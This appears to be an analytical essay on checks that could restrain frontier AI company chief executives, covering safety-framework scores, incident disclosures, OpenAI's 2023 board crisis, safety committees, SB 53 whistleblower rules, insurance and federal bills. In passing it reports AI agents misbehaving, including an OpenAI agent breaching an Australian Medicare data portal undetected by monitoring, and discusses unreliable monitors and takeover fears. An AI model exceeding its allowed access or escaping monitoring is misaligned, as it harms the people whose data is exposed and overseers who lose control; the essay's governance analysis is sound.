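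Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A rule that specified what staff could share would protect them better than a general promise of openness. The November agreements provide some of that clarity, but they also require OpenAI's involvement in many conversations, which makes it harder for an employee to raise a concern privately. Korbak called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

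### Scoring what companies promise on paper

Evaluators can see inside a company only when it invites them, but anyone can read its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it fulfils completely. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others checked every score for consistency.

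The governance score covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, transparency and risk culture, which includes the tone that leaders set.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in the table whose founders cannot elect most of the board by their own votes, have the highest governance scores. With only five companies, this would happen by chance one time in ten. There are also other explanations, including that both had been publishing and revising frameworks for longer than the rest.

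The companies scored low on governance, but a company that copied the best answer any of the twelve gave on each governance criterion would score 75%. Only Anthropic described in any detail a dedicated executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies write down, which makes culture and tone especially hard to score. A chief executive's actual response to bad news does not affect the score, which depends only on what the framework says. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the customary report on its tests. Their method gives credit for having a commitment even if the company doesn't keep it, so a company can lose more points by honestly withdrawing a promise than by breaking it. The researchers scored the version of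 Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 change on pausing.

### Incidents, weak methods and changed decisions

A company can disclose incidents without admitting that its safety methods are weak, or admit the weakness without changing what it does. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This count does not show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies' agents, because a company that looks harder finds more cases. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its spring report, and it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

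In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may have been slow to discover the breach or slow to report it. Outsiders could tell which if AI companies had to report the date they became aware of an incident, as makers of medical devices must for defects. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility within a day of finding the evidence.

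Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, conceded in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team moved towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It saw more promise in tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used monitors based on them, but the team considered them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. It also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that it may change a model's behaviour only in situations like those in training.

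| When in 2026 | Who | What they admitted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Quick biology tests no longer supported a strong claim of low risk | It replaced its promise to pause with a narrower one |
| August | OpenAI | Its monitoring had failed to detect the breach in time | It expanded monitoring, having already stopped some training |
| September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | No company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale at full speed for much longer | OpenAI backed a joint slowdown but kept releasing models |
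| September | Sam Altman | OpenAI had too much safety work to do to become a public company that year | It ruled out a listing in 2026 |
| December | Anthropic's interpretability team | Its monitors were not reliable enough to be a primary defence | It changed its research priorities |

Conceding that its safety evidence is weak does not always make a company more cautious, as Anthropic's February admission shows. At OpenAI, however, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more data had held up other releases, according to Not For Private Gain. He said management did not push back. Neither the reasons for the delays nor their lengths are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether weak evidence caused them. The testimony does show that a company with a competitive founder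 as chief executive can accept a delay when others have the authority to ask for one.

### Who makes the admissions and what they cost

The most specific admissions came from scientists and technical reports. Chief executives spoke more about the danger of AI in general or the state of the industry. Altman's statement about the listing is an exception, because he linked unfinished safety work at his own company to a decision that could cost it money. The difference may just reflect who knows the details, and a chief executive who lets staff publish unwelcome findings is also admitting something.

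Some disclosures have come with serious consequences. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The attack caused most of that legal trouble, but a detailed report of missed warnings could help the state prove its case. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer.

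Pachocki's statement risked less for his own company because it applied to every company. A leader with a strong competitive identity should find such an admission fairly easy, since it doesn't put their company behind its rivals. Saying that a particular rival has better safety evidence should be much harder. None of the admissions in the table is of this second kind, but ordinary commercial caution would also lead executives to avoid it, because customers and investors could act on the comparison.

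METR could make the comparison itself, since it now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It could run the same test of both companies' monitoring and publish the results. If the chief executive of the company that did worse had praised METR's methods beforehand and attacked them afterwards, that would be better evidence of competitive identity than any of the admissions so far.

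## Governance structures that check a chief executive

Outside evaluators can criticise a frontier AI company in public, but they cannot stop a release. A person or body meant to stop a release needs information that the chief executive does not control, the authority to refuse it, and protection from dismissal for doing so. It also matters whether competitors face the same restraint, because a board that stops only its own company causes the same commercial loss as a chief executive who does so. Economists have tested several checks of this kind in ordinary companies.

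### Independent boards after Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act and new stock-exchange rules required most listed companies to have a majority of directors independent of management and a fully independent audit committee. Chief executives also had to certify the accounts personally. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, treated these changes as a natural experiment, because Congress and the exchanges imposed them on companies regardless of their performance.

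The method measures how the investment gap between overconfident chief executives and others changed after the law. Suppose overconfident chief executives invested 8% of their companies' assets each year before the law and 5.5% after it, while others went from 6% to 5%. Both groups cut back, perhaps because of a weak economy, but the gap shrank from 2 percentage points to 0.5. The method attributes that narrowing to the law.

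In a 2014 working paper, Banerjee and colleagues studied the effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on overconfident chief executives, using about 22,000 yearly observations of American companies between 1992 and 2012. They measured overconfidence with a version of Malmendier and Tate's stock-option method. After the law, the link between overconfidence and investment weakened by about three-quarters when they compared companies in the same industry, and by about 63% when they followed the same companies over time. Companies with overconfident leaders also became less risky, and their profits and market value improved relative to others'. Research spending under such leaders was associated with lower market value before the law but not afterwards, which suggests that boards cut waste but did not make these leaders unusually good at choosing research.

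The law should have changed little at companies that already had independent boards or audit committees in every year from 1998 to 2001, and most of the effects were missing there. This suggests that the independence requirements restrained overconfident chief executives more than the signing requirement did. Every chief executive had to sign the accounts after 2002, so if signing had been the restraint, overconfident chief executives should have changed at both kinds of company.

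Only about 7,500 observations included the necessary board data, so the researchers had less chance of detecting a change at companies that already complied, and one kind of risk fell at those companies too. The law also took effect just after a crash in technology shares, when investors may have turned against bold executives regardless of the law. Banerjee and colleagues found no similar change under the least confident chief executives, which is evidence against a general retreat from risk but is still consistent with investors singling out the boldest leaders.

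Ahmed and Duellman found that independent directors did not make overconfident executives' companies quicker to record losses. The two results are compatible if directors are better at questioning a spending plan, which management brings to them for approval, than at finding a problem management has not reported. A worrying safety test result could be one of those unreported problems.

The reform would also have less effect at companies with a controlling founder. The exchanges exempt a company from the independent-majority rule if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, although the company still needs an independent audit committee. SpaceX and Meta qualify, and even their independent directors owe their seats to the founder they supervise.

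### Shareholder lawsuits

Shareholders who lose money after a company misleads them can sue together in a securities class action. They have to show that executives lied or were reckless about the truth. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018) studied American companies from 1996 to 2012 and found that those with overconfident chief executives were about a third more likely to face such a suit in a given year (about 6%, against 4.5% for other companies). Overconfidence among other senior executives raised the risk further.

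Before Sarbanes-Oxley, a chief executive's overconfidence raised the risk of a lawsuit only at companies that did not yet meet the law's main requirements, and the effect shrank at those companies afterwards. The lawsuits also seem to have reduced overconfidence. Chief executives showed fewer signs of it after a suit, and companies that had been sued were less likely to hire an overconfident successor.

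A fall in the share price could produce part of the apparent change in behaviour. Lawsuits usually follow such falls. A lower share price also reduces the profit an executive gives up by holding options, so the executive may look less overconfident without having learned anything. The researchers report that their results hold after adjusting for share performance.

Investor suits leave large gaps as a check on AI companies. They protect investors, who have nothing to sue over if a dangerous release raises the share price, and they come only after the event. They hardly apply to OpenAI, because its shares do not trade publicly. At a listed company, the threat of a suit should discourage executives from overstating safety evidence, but lawyers may advise them to say less instead of admitting more.

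### New lenders and closer monitoring

Banks repeatedly face a decision that resembles the decision to pause. Suppose a borrower who owes $50 million starts missing payments. The manager can lend more in the hope of a recovery, set money aside for a probable loss, or write the loan off. Whoever approved the loan has a personal reason to keep hoping for a recovery.

*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, banks set aside more for losses and wrote off more bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures, so the bad loans are less likely to have driven the managers out. These findings support the idea that a new person sees a failing commitment more clearly. But new managers, like the new chief executives who recalled more products, can also blame a predecessor, and a large early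 write-off makes their later results look better.

Managers may also leave for reasons connected with the bank's prospects. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they reached retirement age. Their successors set aside more money for future losses and lent less, so a change of leader made banks more cautious even when nobody had forced it. The banks' share prices fell afterwards, perhaps because investors learned about bad loans the previous chief executive had hidden, or because they thought the new one was too timid.

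The prospect of losing control of a decision can also lead people to understate risk. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation of commitment in commercial lending. But some lenders avoided these interventions by refusing to downgrade a borrower's risk rating, then increased their commitment to that borrower. At an AI company, a rule that hands a decision to the board at a danger threshold would create the same temptation to underrate a model's danger as Anthropic's old pause rule did. The board would need someone outside the project to assign the rating.

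### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but could not make the dismissal last. The company was controlled by a nonprofit board with six members. Three were insiders: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the board's chair, Greg Brockman; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Three other directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, so Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority.

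On Friday 17 November, those four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a statement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that day, and Mira Murati became interim chief executive.

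Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. The directors had also approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic, but the companies did not merge. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

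Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. Altman gave up his board seat but regained one in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority and had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full review.

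OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman but little information of its own. Its case depended heavily on Sutskever's complaints about Altman, and Sutskever soon changed sides. Employees had to choose between the board's unexplained accusation and a leader most of them knew. They also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

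Microsoft's offer removed the directors' remaining leverage. If they had held firm, most of the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, leaving OpenAI's board with almost nobody to carry out its mission. Altman's power came from the support of employees and investors rather than from votes. The episode is weaker evidence about disputes over safety, because the directors had not dismissed him for refusing a pause. Their failure could also reflect poor preparation more than a flaw in the structure. A board that had gathered documents, warned Microsoft and chosen a successor in advance might have prevailed.

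### A committee and a trust

Dismissing a chief executive to stop one release puts the rest of the company's work at risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can instead hold back a single model and leave the chief executive in place. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. Since OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, who has power over the nonprofit, a change to the committee would also draw the attorney general's attention.

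Kolter said the committee had requested two delays. No other internal check at a frontier AI company has as strong a demonstrated record. However, the committee's power over releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which came mostly from an unreleased model. The committee can ask for data and order safeguards, but management still runs the tests and knows which results exist.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board but cannot itself halt a model. The company's directors would have to order Amodei to stop, or replace him if he refused. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, but that notice would not necessarily include test results before a release.

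Anthropic's trust began appointing directors in 2024, but no public record shows its appointees overruling Amodei on a safety decision. That could mean they lacked the will or the information to overrule him, or that he never proposed anything they opposed. The trustees are better protected than ordinary directors because they choose their own successors. But they could face the same pressure that defeated OpenAI's board, because Anthropic's employees hold shares, competitors would hire them, and the company now has public investors who would lose money in a crisis.

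### Employees who report a danger

A board committee can act only on what it knows, and employees often know first. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, so employees can compare the company's conduct with a public document. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53, when it was still a bill, as part of a shift in state proposals from liability towards transparency after a controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

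The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious AI incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by strong evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

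Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those the employee accuses of wrongdoing. A warning about the chief executive can therefore reach the board without going through the chief executive. But a report shared only once a quarter could arrive too late if a company releases a model 27 days after warning about it.

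These provisions do not protect engineers outside safety teams, contractors or journalists' sources. The list of people to whom an employee may report omits outside evaluators, so the act alone would not protect someone who told METR about a danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, whereas a 2026 federal draft had no such condition. A warning about harm that builds up over many small incidents may therefore fall outside SB 53's definition.

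The public cannot yet tell how often employees use the law. The attorney general's first annual report on their disclosures, which will be anonymized, is due in 2027. A large number of disclosures could mean either that there is more danger or that employees have more trust in the reporting channel.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company it covers. It can charge more to cover a poorly guarded model, demand safety measures or refuse cover. But insurance also weakens the company's motive to be careful, because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

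The case for insurance is strongest when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. It can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. A safety measure that halves the chance saves the company $25 million a year, so the company will not buy it if it costs $60 million a year. Now suppose the law requires $200 billion of cover, and the insurer charges the expected loss of $200 million a year. Halving the chance then saves $100 million a year in premiums, so the same measure pays for itself.

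An insurance premium would influence an overconfident chief executive, who would have to pay it even if they were certain that the model was safe and rejected the insurer's estimate. Trout lists overconfident founders and the race for market share among the reasons frontier AI could benefit from insurance.

The insurer also has to understand the risks it covers. Critics of regulation by insurance cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. If several insurers competed for a handful of AI companies, a company could choose the least demanding insurer. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. A company could not satisfy the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

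Insurance policies usually exclude catastrophic risks, and Trout does not expect the market to create this arrangement without a mandate. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research. An insurer owned by the developers would also lead competitors to inspect one another's precautions. Each would share the cost of the others' disasters, so all would have a financial stake in whether a rival admitted that its evidence was weak.

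### Proposals before Congress

Boards, trusts and committees each bind only one company. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal rules that would cover all frontier AI companies. He compared AI models with aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei had earlier favoured transparency laws, arguing that legislators did not yet know enough about the risks to write good detailed rules.

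His November plan goes further by letting the government block risky training as well as releases, putting evaluators inside the companies, and imposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

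| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Compliance with federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None described | None described | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

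The FRONTIER Act has changed most since the summer. In July it had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill drops that provision, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. An earlier federal draft that led to the bill also contained whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

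The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would cover decisions that the other checks mostly miss. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and the regulator could require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm that their models' actions cause to other people, which would give insurers a larger risk to price.

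Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. If AI agents could take over the internet within a year, as Amodei feared in September, the evaluators would arrive too late. In a smaller but faster step, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors are easier to arrange than government inspectors, but a chief executive who can choose and replace them can also ignore them more easily.

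### Capture, capacity and lost boldness

Amodei is asking the government to regulate his competitors under a plan he wrote. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but disagrees that the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

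Regulatory capture depends on how a rule's costs fall on different companies, as well as on who drafted it. A testing regime that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. David Sacks raised a similar objection in October to a bill he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold Sacks thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher. Sacks conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, so a higher threshold, or one that rises over time, would address much of the objection.

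The waiting period in Amodei's plan has a subtler advantage for the leading company, which would keep its lead. Suppose Anthropic finished a much stronger model 60 days before OpenAI, and each had to wait 90 days before using its model to build the next. Anthropic could begin on day 90 and OpenAI on day 150, so the lead would still be 60 days. A leader who wanted to stay first could support such a rule without giving up any of that lead. Whatever Amodei's motive, the rule would also give both companies and their evaluators three more months to find a danger.

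A regulator can also be too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, argues that an approval requirement is effective only to the extent that the responsible agency has the staff and tools to test every new model. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A strong regulator creates a different risk, because an administration that can block a model for safety reasons could use the same power against a company that has refused it something else. Amodei's June proposal called for safeguards against political favouritism, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why such safeguards matter.

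Checks may also suppress useful boldness. A board that vetoed every uncertain project would lose the benefit of moderate overconfidence in Goel and Thakor's model. The Sarbanes-Oxley results are mildly reassuring, since companies with overconfident leaders invested less after the reform but became more valuable. They seem to have cut mostly poor projects. But this result is an average, and some boards may have blocked good projects. Those boards also did not have to judge research as uncertain as a new AI model. A power to delay one release pending a specific test suppresses less boldness than a power to reject whole lines of work.

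### The checks compared on four tests

| Check | Independent information | Power to stop | Protected from the chief executive | Rivals bound too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent corporate board | Limited | Yes | Yes, unless the executive controls the votes | Listed companies |
| Shareholder lawsuit | Yes, through the courts | No | Yes | Listed companies |
| New decision-maker | Depends on staff | Yes | Not if the executive appoints them | No |
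| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Limited | Yes | On paper, though two directors lost their seats in 2023 | No |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can demand data | Yes, for releases | Yes, on paper | No |
| Anthropic's trust | Limited | Only through its directors | Largely | No |
| SB 53 whistleblower | Yes | No | Can sue after retaliation | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | By refusing cover | Yes, if the company cannot switch insurers | Yes |
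| Amodei's November plan | Yes | Yes, including training | Yes | Yes, in the United States |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Yes | Yes | Depends on who hires the testers | Yes, in the United States |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes, including limits on pace | Yes | Yes, in the United States |

The checks that do best on all four tests are still only proposals. None of the checks already in force at an AI company combines good information with the power to stop a release, but some could make up for each other's gaps. At OpenAI, for example, a whistleblower who lacks that power can inform a committee that has it. At SpaceX or Meta, the same warning would reach directors whom the chief executive can replace.

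How much it matters whether rivals are also bound depends on why a chief executive would refuse to stop. If the main reason is a personal unwillingness to lose to a particular competitor, directors who do not share that rivalry can correct for it within one company. If commercial pressure would lead anyone to continue, the directors face the same losses and may approve the release themselves. OpenAI's committee obtained two delays while its rivals were free to continue, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always defeat an internal check. A request to hold back a finished model for six months while Anthropic or Google released theirs would be a much harder test.
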